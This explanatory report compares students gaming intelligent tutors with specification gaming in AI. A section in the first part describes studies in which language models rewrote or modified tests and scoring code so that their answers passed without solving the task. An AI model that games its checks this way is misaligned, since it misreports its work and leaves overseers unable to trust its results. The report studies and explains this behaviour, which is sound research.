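# Students gaming intelligent tutors compared with specification gaming in AI

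## What tutors measure, and what gaming and specification gaming mean

An intelligent tutor is software that guides a student through problems step by step. It gives feedback on each answer and hints on request, and many tutors also keep a running estimate of what the student knows. Most students work through the problems roughly as the designers hoped, but some do what education researchers call gaming the system. They click through the hints until the answer appears, or type in numbers until the software accepts one, and finish the problems without learning the material.

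AI researchers use a similar term, "specification gaming", for when an AI system satisfies an objective as its designer wrote it but misses what the designer meant. Tutor designers have spent more than two decades trying to stop students from gaming, and AI developers now face what looks like a very similar problem.

### One step in a tutor

The Cognitive Tutors, which were developed at Carnegie Mellon University and teach mathematics, are among the best-known intelligent tutors. About 6% of US high schools had them by the 2005–06 school year, according to Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), in *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*. Students used the software once or twice a week and spent their other lessons with a teacher.

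One Cognitive Tutor lesson teaches scatterplots, which show how two quantities relate by plotting a point for each pair of values. The tutor gives the student a set of data and splits the work into steps: choosing two variables, choosing a scale for each axis, labeling the axes, and plotting the points. A student with the common misconception that a scatterplot takes the same variables as a bar graph may pick one variable that names categories and one that is a number. The answer immediately turns red. Baker, Corbett and Koedinger explain in *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* that the tutor also shows a short text about the mistake, because the answer points to a larger misconception. The student can then try again as many times as needed.

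A student who is stuck can click a button for a hint. The first hint deals with the idea behind the step. Further clicks bring more specific hints, and the last one, which tutor researchers call the bottom-out hint, states the answer. This keeps students from getting stuck for good, since they can enter the answer and move on to the next step or problem.

Meanwhile, the tutor keeps a mastery estimate for each skill in the lesson, which is the probability that the student knows the skill given their responses so far. It uses these estimates to pick problems that exercise weak skills, and it holds back new material until the estimate for every skill in the current section reaches 95%.

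ASSISTments, the other tutor that Baker, Walonoski and colleagues studied, differs from a Cognitive Tutor in that it first presents a complete problem and breaks it into steps only if the student has trouble. The problems are modelled on questions from the Massachusetts state mathematics exam. After a wrong answer, the student gets feedback and then a series of supplementary questions, one for each skill the problem requires. The hints work as they do in a Cognitive Tutor, and the last one states the answer. But the version in use in 2008 drew problems from fixed sets instead of using an estimate of mastery to choose them, so students advanced by reaching the end of a set.

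Both programs work from recorded answers and hint requests because they can't directly measure what a student understands about scatterplots. A proxy is a quantity that a system measures or rewards in place of the intended goal. Tutors use completed problems as a proxy and, where the software computes one, a mastery estimate. These are reasonable proxies as long as the student is trying to learn.

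### Gaming, hint abuse and systematic guessing

Gaming means trying to succeed in a tutor by exploiting its properties instead of thinking through the material. In Cognitive Tutors and ASSISTments it takes two main forms. Hint abuse is requesting hints in quick succession, skipping past the conceptual hint and those after it, to reach the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer needed to finish the step. Systematic guessing is entering answers one after another until the tutor accepts one, for example by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in a number field or trying every checkbox in a multiple-choice question.

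Guessing and hint abuse both exploit features that designers added to help students. Immediate feedback corrects misconceptions early, but it also lets students guess until they get the right answer. The bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, helps students who are really stuck, but students who never tried can use it too. Baker and colleagues also list cases that involve neither hints nor guesses, such as choosing material one has already memorised, or restarting problems in a tutor that saves only at the end of each one.

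None of this breaks the software's rules. In 2004 Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, distinguished gaming, which generally takes advantage of a system's loopholes, from cheating, which directly violates its rules. They gave the example of the SAT, the US college admissions test. Preparation companies teach students to guess better by studying how the questions are built, and people generally accept this, but not cheating on the test.

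The behaviour is much older than its name. Baker's retrospective on this research, *Gaming the System*, traces the first report to Tait, Hartley and Anderson in 1973, who were studying computer lessons delivered by teletype, a terminal that printed its output on paper. More reports followed in the 1990s, and in 2000 Aleven and Koedinger described "hint abuse" and linked it to poorer learning. Some researchers and teachers called the general phenomenon "sleazing", a term coined by a high-school student, but it was too pejorative to catch on in print. Baker could not think of a better term and held a contest, which Desney Tan won with "gaming the system".

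The term appeared in two 2004 papers, the classroom study just mentioned and one showing that a machine-learned model could detect gaming. Baker has regretted the classroom study's title ever since, because it classes gaming as off-task behaviour, along with chatting and staring into space, a view the group dropped after that paper. The change makes sense, because a student who is guessing systematically is looking at the screen and getting through problems, and can look hard-working from across the room.

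"Gaming the system" is also a broader term than "hint abuse", which describes the misuse of one button. The broader term suggests comparisons with other settings where people work to meet a measure, and Baker points to research on schools under test-based accountability and on hospitals under targets in the English health service.

### How many students game

Baker and colleagues estimated that 10–40% of students game at least some of the time, across the tutors researchers had studied by 2008. The figure varies with the tutor and at least as much with the counting method.

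In the 2004 study, two observers watched five middle-school classes at two suburban schools while 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, worked through the scatterplot lesson over two class periods. They watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed beforehand, out of the corner of their eye so that the student would not notice. They coded gaming only when they saw several rapid wrong answers or hint requests within the 20 seconds. Baker and colleagues collected 563 of these observations, about eight per student. They saw 24% of the students gaming at least once and 11% gaming more than a tenth of the time. Gaming took up only 3% of the observed time, compared with 11% for off-task conversation.

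If a student games 5% of the time and the glances are independent, the chance that at least one of eight glances catches the gaming is only about one in three. So the 24% probably understates how many of these students ever gamed, while the 3% is a fairer guide to how much gaming went on in the room.

Counting actions instead of students gives a very different result. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, cites a 2006 study by Aleven and colleagues in which 30% of students' actions were fast, consecutive help requests. That figure doesn't show how many students made the requests. It is also bound to look large beside a share of time, because a student who clicks through five hints in a few seconds adds five actions to the total, while one who thinks for two minutes and then answers adds only one.

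A third method is to run a detector, a program that looks for patterns of gaming, over the tutor's records. Baker and Gowda (2010), in *An Analysis of the Differences in the Frequency of Students’ Disengagement*, used detectors to compare an urban, a rural and a suburban high school whose students all used the same geometry tutor. A detector can cover far more work than a classroom observer, but its count is only as accurate as its model of what gaming looks like.

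The prevalence of gaming also depends on the setting. A colleague once asked Baker why gaming was worth studying, since students who gamed in the colleague's laboratory stopped when she told them to. In the classrooms Baker's group observed, students told to stop would typically start again as soon as the teacher walked away. A prevalence figure from a laboratory would therefore be of little use to a school. The 24% and 30% figures can't be compared directly, because one is a share of students and the other is a share of clicks.

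### Reward, proxies and specification gaming

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The system, which researchers call an agent, takes an action, and a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. The designer does not have to spell out how to do the task, but the reward has to stand in for everything the designer wants. This makes it a proxy in the same sense as the completed problems in a tutor.

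It is easy to choose a bad reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on the blue one but also when it lies upside down on the table. The agent learned to flip the block over. In another case, an agent steered a boat in a racing game. It was meant to finish the race quickly, but it also received some reward for hitting green blocks along the track, to make the task easier to learn. It went round in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. This case is closer to a tutor, which also gives credit for individual steps.

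Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute it to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did its job. One of their examples is a student who is rewarded for good homework marks and exploits a loophole in the task by copying the right answers from someone else instead of learning the material.

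The post uses the homework student as an illustration and offers no data on real students. Most schools forbid copying, so it would count as cheating under the distinction that Baker and colleagues drew in 2004. A student who clicks through to a bottom-out hint fits the definition better, because the tutor provides the hint button, accepts the answer and counts the step as done, even though the student hasn't learned it. Researchers have also measured this behavior extensively.

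Gaming a tutor and specification gaming are both examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Correct answers are decent evidence of skill when a student is trying to solve the problem, but much weaker evidence when the student is trying to get answers accepted by any available means. The tutor's record may look the same in either case.

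*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between proxy and goal clearly because it measures both in a programming task. Language models were given an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. The model received one file with the puzzle and a blank for the solution, and another with a test that checks the solution. It could edit both. During training, it earned reward whenever the test passed. The researchers also kept a second score, never used in training, that was positive only if the answer solved the original puzzle. They counted a case as reward hacking when the test passed but the second score was 0.

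One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was first trained on about 15,600 worked solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it hacked on roughly 96% of the problems in the final evaluation, nearly always by rewriting the test so that any answer would pass. Its training reward had risen while its real success at the puzzle had collapsed. Of eight models that went through reinforcement learning without first training on the worked solutions, only two learned to hack.

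Khalifa and colleagues left the loophole in their environment open to study which models would use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead checked a set of programming tasks beforehand to make them robust to cheating. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models from several developers that still tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

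Some researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably. In this report, specification gaming is the general term, and reward hacking is specification gaming by an AI system trained or scored with a reward.

The test that Khalifa and colleagues apply fits a tutor almost word for word: the software accepts the step, and the student does not know the skill. Their hidden second score also has a counterpart in the written test that researchers give students after the lesson, where there are no hints to click. The two problems therefore seem to have the same structure, and education has the longer record of attempted solutions. Tutor designers have blocked or slowed shortcuts, detected gaming and responded to it, changed what counts as success, and rewritten the lessons, and they have often measured what happened to the students afterwards. If the two problems really are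 alike, what do two decades of those fixes show?

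## How problem completion and mastery estimates can come apart from learning

Any fix for gaming depends on which proxy the student is exploiting. In a Cognitive Tutor, that can be problem completion or the mastery estimate. The two are easy to confuse because both rise when a student works honestly. But a step is complete once the tutor accepts an answer, so completion depends on the student's last action on that step, while the mastery estimate depends on the first. A student who clicks through the hints on every step will finish the problem but barely raise the estimate.

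### Finishing a problem

Students can complete problems through systematic guessing or hint abuse, because the tutor accepts a right answer however the student found it. In the 2008 version of ASSISTments, which had no mastery threshold, these tactics were enough to get a student through the material.

Some tutors' last hints stop short of the answer, though. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) compares two kinds of Cognitive Tutor. Students at Carnegie Mellon used a tutor for the programming language Lisp in an unsupervised lab, so the last hint had to name an action that would work; otherwise, a stuck student could not have continued. The high-school mathematics tutors were always used with a teacher in the room, and their last hint often stopped just short of the answer so that the student would ask for help. The developers also trained teachers not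 to simply supply the answer.

Students in such a classroom can't always finish a step just by clicking for hints, but they can still guess or ask whoever is at the next computer. Corbett and colleagues report that neighbours did help each other, which could be good for learning but made the tutor's records a less reliable measure of what each student knew.

### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

Cognitive Tutors estimate mastery with Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. Corbett and Anderson introduced it in 1994, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). The model handles each skill separately and assumes that a student either knows the skill or doesn't, and never forgets it once learned. The tutor can't directly measure whether a student knows a skill, so it estimates the probability from the student's right and wrong answers.

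The calculation needs four numbers for each skill:

- Initial knowledge, L₀, is the probability that the student knows the skill before the first chance to use it in the tutor.
- Learning, T, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up at any one opportunity to practise.
- Guess, G, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill gets the step right anyway.
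- Slip, S, is the probability that a student who knows the skill gets the step wrong.

Developers set these values in advance by fitting the model to records from a representative group of students. The tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe then adjust the values for each student, based on how many errors the student makes on a short set of required problems. The example below omits this adjustment.

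At each opportunity to use a skill, the tutor updates its estimate in two stages. Call the current estimate L. If the student gets the step right, the tutor first calculates

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The top line is the probability that the student knows the skill and didn't slip. The bottom line adds the other way of getting a right answer, which is not knowing the skill and guessing. If the student gets the step wrong, the calculation becomes

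L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

where the two possibilities are a slip by someone who knows the skill and an ordinary error by someone who doesn't. Either way, the tutor then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The learning probability T is the same after a right or wrong answer. The model assumes that students learn from practice and has no term for whether they were paying attention.

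Once every mastery estimate in a section reaches the 0.95 threshold, the tutor treats the section as mastered without giving a separate exam. Researchers can test students to check whether the tutor's decisions were right.

The inputs to these formulas matter as much as the formulas themselves. Cognitive Tutors usually score only the student's first action on a step and count a hint request as an error. Corbett and colleagues likewise use first attempts when they plot how a group's error rate on a skill falls with practice. This is sensible because a right answer is weaker evidence of skill once a hint, or an earlier answer turning red, has given the student new information.

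### A worked example

Suppose a skill has hypothetical parameters of 0.3 for initial knowledge, 0.1 for learning, 0.2 for guess and 0.1 for slip.

If a student answers the first step correctly, the tutor divides 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 by 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and gets 0.66. Adding the chance of learning, 0.1 × 0.34, raises the estimate to 0.69. If the student starts with a hint request instead, the tutor divides 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 by 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59 and gets 0.05. The learning stage then raises the estimate to 0.15.

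| First action on each step | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer every time | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Hint request or wrong answer every time | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

A student who starts with a 0.3 probability of knowing the skill can reach the mastery threshold of 0.95 with three correct first answers. The model is easier to follow in odds, the probability that the student knows the skill divided by the probability that they don't. With these parameters, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 4.5 and an error divides them by 8, before the small addition for learning. The threshold corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

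The student who always asks for hints can finish any number of problems, but the mastery estimate settles at about 0.114 here. It doesn't fall to zero because the learning stage keeps adding a little back. Setting the new estimate equal to the old one gives the exact value, T(1 − G)/(1 − G − S). Systematic guessing in a number field leads to about the same estimate, because the first guess is nearly always wrong and the tutor doesn't score the later guess that happens to be right.

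This protection comes from the scoring convention. If the tutor scored the answer it finally accepted, every answer copied from a bottom-out hint would count as correct, and the same student would pass 0.95 in three steps. But the convention also penalizes honest students. If a student who has reached 0.92 after two correct answers asks for a hint on the third step just to be sure, the estimate drops to 0.63.

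The value at which the estimate settles depends heavily on the learning parameter. *BEAGLE* (2026), a project that simulates learners with software agents, uses an initial estimate of 0.10, learning of 0.25, guess of 0.20 and slip of 0.05. With those values, the estimate for a simulated learner who got every answer wrong would move towards about 0.27, more than twice its starting value. The project prevents this for certain skills by freezing their estimates.

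*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* also analyses the model's fixed points, the values at which the estimate stops changing. It finds that requiring the model to behave reasonably significantly constrains the parameters. Such constraints matter because, with the guess and slip values from the worked example, a learning parameter above about 0.83 would put the hint abuser's fixed point over the mastery threshold, and the student could "master" the skill by clicking hints.

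Corbett and colleagues found values that high when they fitted the model to an algebra lesson about objects moving vertically, such as a cannonball fired into the air. The best-fitting learning parameter was 0.84 for labelling the table and 1.0 for copying a time given in the question into it. At 1.0, the model treats every student as having learned the skill after one opportunity, however they answered. The harder skills, such as writing the formula or finding the time at which the ball reaches a given height, had values between 0.32 and 0.47. Since a section requires mastery of every skill, the harder skills would still hold the hint abuser back.

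### Moving on without mastery

Students used the high-school tutors for only about 25 to 45 hours a year and had to get through most of the curriculum in that time, so the developers set a maximum number of problems for each section. A student who mastered every skill in a section "graduated" to the next one, and the tutor "promoted" a student who reached the maximum without mastering them all.

A student who clicks through the hints never gets near the 0.95 mastery threshold, but does finish problems, and after enough of them the tutor promotes the student to the next section anyway. This student has to do more problems than a classmate who knows the material, because the tutor keeps bringing up the same skills while the mastery estimate is low. The extra problems take time, though perhaps not much if each one takes only a few seconds of clicking.

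Sometimes most students have left a section by promotion, without mastering all its skills. At the Pittsburgh high school where Corbett and colleagues did much of their research, an average of 18% of students mastered all the skills in a section. Mastery was far more common in a later trial of the Cognitive Tutor Algebra I course. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (2018), an analysis of the trial's records, reports that in the first year students mastered about 85% of the sections they worked on, except in Connecticut. Outside Texas, about 13–15% of sections ended in promotion.

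These figures don't measure how many of the promoted students were gaming. A student who tries hard but keeps making mistakes also runs out of problems, and gets the same mastery estimate as one who requests a hint at every step, because the model counts hint requests as errors.

Students who are promoted without mastery may still have benefited from the tutor. *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2017) examined whether the algebra tutor was less effective for students who often moved on without mastery, and found that it may have been more effective for them. Perhaps struggling students have more to gain from the practice, even if they don't reach the threshold. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake for a designer to treat every promotion as a failure or as evidence of gaming.

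### Guessing right on the first try

A student who lacks a skill can raise its mastery estimate only by getting a first action right, which is easiest when the action is a choice from a short menu. If a student doesn't know the skill in the worked example, but every step that uses it offers a menu of two options, three random picks have a one in eight chance of all being right. The estimate would then be 0.98.

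That is the chance on the first three steps only. The student can keep going and can recover from wrong picks. Even from the resting point of 0.11, three correct answers in a row raise the estimate to just over 0.95. Ten coin tosses contain a run of three heads slightly more than half the time. If crossing the threshold once is enough to check the skill off, a student guessing at random has at least an even chance of getting it checked off within ten steps.

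The problem arises because the example assumes that a student without the skill gets a step right 20% of the time, when guessing between two options succeeds 50% of the time. Setting the guess parameter to 0.5 makes each correct answer weaker evidence, so the mastery estimate passes 0.95 only after six correct answers in a row from the start. A student picking at random gets the first six steps right only one time in 64. But a student who knows the skill now also needs six correct answers, which is one reason researchers have looked for better scoring rules.

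Menus with more options make a lucky run of guesses much less likely. With four options, the chance of three correct picks in a row is one in 64, even if the guess parameter stays at 0.2. When the student has to type a number, the chance is usually close to zero. A section also requires mastery of every skill, so a lucky run on one menu won't complete it.

The two exploits therefore need different fixes. Removing the answer from the last hint makes completion harder to game, but doesn't stop students from guessing on a two-option menu. Adding options to the menu protects the mastery estimate, but a patient student can still finish the step by trying them all.

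### Reaching mastery and doing worse on the test

The mastery estimate can also overstate learning when nobody is guessing. Corbett and colleagues tested it with the Lisp tutor, where 25 students worked through five sections until they had mastered every skill and took three tests along the way. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86%, but the students averaged 88%, 81% and 81%.

These are quite good predictions of the class average. The mastery criterion also seems to have helped the students. In the mastery group, 56% earned an A (at least 90% correct), compared with 24% of a second group that did only the required problems. But the model overestimated the students' performance on all three tests, and the researchers wanted to know why.

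The researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked in the tutor but failed elsewhere. They rejected lost motivation as an explanation because the students who fell furthest below their predicted scores spent longer on the test than the more successful ones. They also rejected forgetting, because the time since students had studied a topic made no difference to the size of the prediction error.

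One of their examples involves the Skill Meter, a panel that shows students their mastery estimates as a row of bars, with a checkmark beside each skill they have mastered. A student who doesn't know which Lisp operation a problem calls for might try one without a checkmark. The tutor picks problems to exercise weak skills, so this guess could often be right, and correct first actions raise the mastery estimate. On a test without the Skill Meter, the student would not know which operation to choose.

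Janet Schofield, who studied a Pittsburgh classroom that used a Cognitive Tutor, saw students compete to raise the bars on their skill meters and be first to get the skills checked off. Corbett and colleagues mention this as evidence that the tutor motivates students, and it may well have done so. But the students were also treating a measure of their learning as a target.

The algebra lesson provided another example, from real data. Students had to calculate an object's height at a given time, and many problems asked for this twice. Students made fewer mistakes on the second question than on the first, then more again on the first question of the next problem. On the second question, they could repeat what they had just done without recalling the method. When the researchers fitted the model to the first questions alone, the learning parameter was 0.22. Including the second questions doubled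 it to 0.44, so a tutor using the combined figure would overestimate how fast students learned by a factor of two.

These students were not necessarily gaming the tutor. Someone who copies the pattern of the last question may sincerely think they have understood it. But the result resembles reward hacking in one respect, because behaviour that succeeds in training doesn't carry over to the task the designer cared about.

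A further experiment with the Lisp tutor shows most clearly that students can differ in how much they have learned even when the tutor judges that they have all mastered the same skills. One group of 18 students used the standard version, and another group of 21 used a version that gave extra feedback on the facts behind the exercises, such as how data structures work. Both groups continued until the tutor judged that they had mastered every skill, which took an average of 39.8 problems with the standard version and 38.7 with the extra feedback. On the test of that material, the standard group scored 86% and the extra-feedback group scored 96%. Half of the standard group got an A, compared with 90% of the extra-feedback group.

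### What gaming does to the model

A student who games the tutor distorts their own record. Gaming could also distort the mastery estimates of everyone who uses the tutor afterwards, because developers fit the model's parameters to data from many students, including any who gamed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much gaming might damage learner models in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*. They treated gaming as a form of data poisoning, a computer security term for feeding misleading examples to a machine-learning model to spoil what it learns. The term fits the effect of gaming better than the motive, since a student clicking through hints wants to finish the lesson and probably isn't trying to corrupt the data.

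The researchers used two sets of real student records. One, from ASSISTments, contained 942,752 records from 1,709 middle-school students between 2004 and 2006. The other, from a Cognitive Tutor for algebra, followed 59 high-school students for a school year. They trained three types of model on each set: Bayesian Knowledge Tracing; the Additive Factors Model, a regression that predicts correct answers partly from how often a student has practised a skill; and Deep Knowledge Tracing, which uses a neural network.

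They set aside 20% of the data for testing and added simulated gaming to the rest, in proportions of 5%, 25% and 50%. They then used AUC to measure how well each model predicted right and wrong answers in the unaltered test data. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

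| Simulated gaming | What the researchers did to the training data | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Changed correct answers to wrong ones, with a one-second response time | −15.2% |
| Hint abuse | Inserted bursts of three to five hint requests, often followed by a quick correct answer | −1.83% (ASSISTments only) |
| Systematic guessing | Inserted quick wrong answers ending in a correct one | Close to 0 |

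Random guessing did by far the most harm. The worst result was a 28.08% drop for the Additive Factors Model on the Cognitive Tutor data, with half the training data poisoned. Deep Knowledge Tracing lost as much as 23.8% on the ASSISTments data. Hint abuse hurt the Additive Factors Model by up to 8.6% when the researchers split the data by skill, but slightly improved its predictions when they split it by student. They tested hint abuse only on ASSISTments because, they say, the system behind the other dataset had no way to request hints. This is odd, since Cognitive Tutors normally have a hint button.

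The ranking doesn't show which behaviour best raises a tutor's mastery estimate without learning. The simulated random guesser only turns right answers into wrong ones, which would lower a student's own estimate. A real student guessing from a two-option menu is right half the time, and those lucky answers, which the simulation leaves out, push the estimate towards 0.95. Flipping answers also directly damages any model that learns from answers, so it isn't surprising that it did more harm than adding a few hint requests.

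Liu and colleagues suggest that students who abuse hints may appear to have mastered a skill, and that the tutor may then give them material that is too hard. First-action scoring should have the opposite effect, as in the worked example, because it counts the hint request as an error and ignores the copied answer. But the simulated student in Liu and colleagues' experiment submits a correct answer after the hints, and a system that credited that answer could overestimate the student's mastery. The experiment can't settle the question because it measured prediction accuracy and didn't examine mastery estimates, which they list as future work.

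Simulated gaming also differs from real gaming. The researchers inserted hint abuse for randomly selected students and questions, while real students choose when to game and may work honestly through one problem and click through the next. The supposedly clean test data also came from real classrooms, and the researchers picked these datasets partly because they contained gaming. A model could therefore score well on the test partly by predicting what gaming students do. This makes the near-zero result for systematic guessing hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect a failure to notice contaminated data as much as robustness to it.

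## When gaming costs students learning

When a student gets through a tutor's problems by gaming it, that alone doesn't show that they learned less than they would have otherwise. To measure the effect on learning, researchers need a record of who gamed and a test that students can't game, and the 2004 classroom study by Baker and colleagues had both.

### Test scores in the 2004 study

The 70 middle-school students watched a presentation about scatterplots the day before they used the tutor. They took a pre-test after the presentation, so that any improvement would reflect the tutor lesson alone, and a post-test after the lesson. Each test asked them to draw a scatterplot from data that included two unsuitable variables. The researchers wrote two versions of the test and gave each version first to half the students, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't be mistaken for learning. The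 average score rose from 40% to 71%.

Students who gamed more did worse on the post-test. The table shows how each behaviour correlated with post-test scores, where −1 means a perfect inverse relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Behaviour | Share of observed time | Correlation with post-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 3% | −0.38 |
| Off-task conversation | 11% | −0.19 |
| Inactivity | 3% | −0.08 |
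| Other solitary off-task behaviour | 1% | −0.08 |
| Talking about the material | 4% | −0.24 |

Gaming predicted post-test scores about as well as the pre-test (a correlation of 0.32) or the end-of-course test that the researchers used to measure general achievement (0.36). When they controlled for both tests, students who gamed more still tended to have lower post-test scores (a correlation of −0.34).

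The result fits poorly with the time-on-task hypothesis, an older idea in education research that students learn less when they spend less time on the material. If lost time were the only problem, off-task conversation should have harmed learning more than gaming did, because it took up nearly four times as much of the lesson. Yet gaming was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically significant correlation. Conversation could still be harmful, since with 70 students the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from about −0.41 to 0.05, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one observed for gaming.

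Baker and colleagues also compared the eight students who gamed most with the 53 whom observers never saw gaming. The frequent gamers averaged 44% on the post-test, while the other group averaged 78%. But the frequent gamers had started far behind, averaging 8% on the pre-test against 49%. Since no frequent gamer had scored above 17% on the pre-test, the researchers also looked at the 24 students who had scored 17% or less but were never seen gaming. These students rose from an average of 7% to 68%, compared with the frequent gamers' 44%.

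That is a gap of 24 percentage points between students with nearly the same pre-test scores. The gap is large but uncertain (p = 0.10), and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 53 points. The grouping is also unreliable because each student was observed only about eight times. One sighting of gaming is around 12% of a student's observations, so it could decide whether that student counted as a frequent gamer.

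Baker, Corbett and Koedinger (2004) say in *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that frequent gamers learned only two-thirds as much as similar students. That is about the ratio of the two groups' post-test scores, 44 to 68. Measured by gains, 36 points against 61, the frequent gamers learned slightly less than 60% as much.

### Harmful gaming and shortcuts that cost little

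Some students who gamed still did well, and Baker's group came to distinguish harmful gaming from gaming that is not associated with poor learning. Harmful gaming happens on steps the student doesn't know. For example, a student who can't choose the variables for a scatterplot misses needed practice by clicking through to the bottom-out hint. But if a student has already labelled a dozen axes, they probably don't need the practice they skip by clicking through the hints on the thirteenth.

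The second student may be using their time sensibly. The main drawback is a lower mastery estimate, which may lead the tutor to assign more problems on a skill the student already has. The extra practice is annoying but shouldn't hurt their test score.

The two students' clicks can look identical, so a program that flags gaming needs an estimate of what each student knows. Baker's group used the student's estimated knowledge of the skill as an input to its detectors. It also used test scores to label the training data. *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group applied the "harmful gaming" label only to students with low pre-test scores and low learning gains.

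This makes sense for a designer who wants to help the students who are losing out. But because the researchers have already left out the gamers who learned well, the detector can't provide independent evidence that gaming is harmful, at least on the data used to train it.

Other behaviour looks like gaming but may be a way of learning. A student who skips to the bottom-out hint might study the answer as a worked example, then use the same method on the next problem. Huang and colleagues also cite research in which students with little prior knowledge learned more when they repeatedly tried wrong answers than when they asked for help.

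In the researchers' own example, a student working on an algebra problem used drop-down menus to match expressions such as (3/5)x to descriptions of what they meant. She did the two easiest steps first and got both right. She then made two wrong choices on the hardest step and two more on another. On a third step, she chose the description she had just tried, and this time it was correct. A detector flagged her last five actions as gaming, but she had spent 8 to 17 seconds on each, and most of her wrong answers were at least related to the right one.

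Huang and colleagues chose this student partly because her test scores had improved so much, so her case shows only that a student can game the tutor and still improve a lot. Such students may not be rare, though. Of the 129 students in that experiment, 31 were in the upper half for both detected gaming and learning gains.

### Does gaming cause the loss?

One result in the 2004 study shows why its correlations shouldn't be read as causes. Students who talked more with the teacher or a classmate about the scatterplot material did worse on the post-test, even after the researchers controlled for the pre-test and general achievement. A likelier explanation than harm from the conversations is that struggling students ask for more help, and teachers may also go over to the students they see gaming.

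Gaming could work the same way. Weak students may game more because the problems are hard for them, and learn less for the same reason. Comparing students with similar pre-test scores helps, but a pre-test on which they average 7% or 8% can't separate them well. A student who nearly understands scatterplots and one who is lost may both score close to zero. The test also doesn't measure students' confidence or how much they care about learning the material.

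Baker and colleagues offered two explanations. Students who game may be trying to perform well in the tutor rather than to learn, in which case they would learn less even on the steps they don't game. Or they may game the steps they find hardest, so that even a little gaming removes the practice they most need. Boredom seemed a less likely explanation, because frequent gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour (15%) as students who were never seen gaming (14%).

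If gaming is only a symptom of how a student approaches the tutor, blocking it could reduce gaming but leave learning unchanged. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility in the same paper.

In *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning*, Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker (2009) looked for the harm in individual steps. They distinguished immediate loss, where a student learns less from the step in question, from aggregate loss, where the student gets less practice. Gaming tended to lead to immediate loss and off-task behaviour to aggregate loss. This fits what happens in a lesson, where a student who stops to chat still has to come back to the step, while a student who games it has moved on.

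Gong, Beck and colleagues (2010), in *The Fine-Grained Impact of Gaming (?) on Learning*, estimated the immediate loss in learning. They used a detector to identify when students were gaming and added this information to a knowledge-tracing model, which could then estimate learning separately for practice with and without gaming. Students learned between one-twelfth and one-fiftieth as efficiently when they were gaming as when they were not.

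In the worked example for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, the learning parameter is 0.1, so a student who doesn't know a skill has a 65% chance of learning it over ten opportunities. Dividing the parameter by 12 cuts that chance to about 8%, and dividing it by 50 cuts it to 2%.

Gong and colleagues also found that students who gamed more learned less even from the practice opportunities where they did not game. These students may have missed earlier material that they now needed, or they may have approached the whole tutor differently. The finding suggests that both of the 2004 explanations may be partly right.

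Even the step-level estimate doesn't isolate the effect of gaming. Gong and colleagues found that students tended to game on skills they knew relatively poorly, and those students might have learned little from those steps anyway. Knowledge tracing also infers learning from later answers, so if a student learns something from a hint but games the next step too, the model could fail to detect that learning unless it accounts for gaming on that step.

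A student's general tendencies seem to matter. In *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*, Muldner, Burleson and colleagues (2011) studied six college physics classes and found that which student was working predicted gaming better than which problem they were working on. They got the same result with high-school students using a Cognitive Tutor for algebra. In figures that Huang and colleagues cite from this research, differences between students explained 50% of the variation in gaming, compared with 19% for differences between problems. Other research found that the lesson mattered more than the student, so the balance probably depends on the tutor.

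If some students are consistently more likely to game, anything else that sets them apart, such as low confidence, could also explain why they learn less. In three experiments with an algebra tutor, Huang and colleagues found that students using a redesigned version tended to game more if they rated themselves worse at maths, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.32. The original version showed no clear relationship.

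The same experiments show that confounding can also hide a link between gaming and learning. In the first experiment, Huang and colleagues used a detector that other researchers had already validated and found almost no correlation between gaming and learning gains. Students who used the original version of the tutor even tended to have higher post-test scores when the detector found more gaming.

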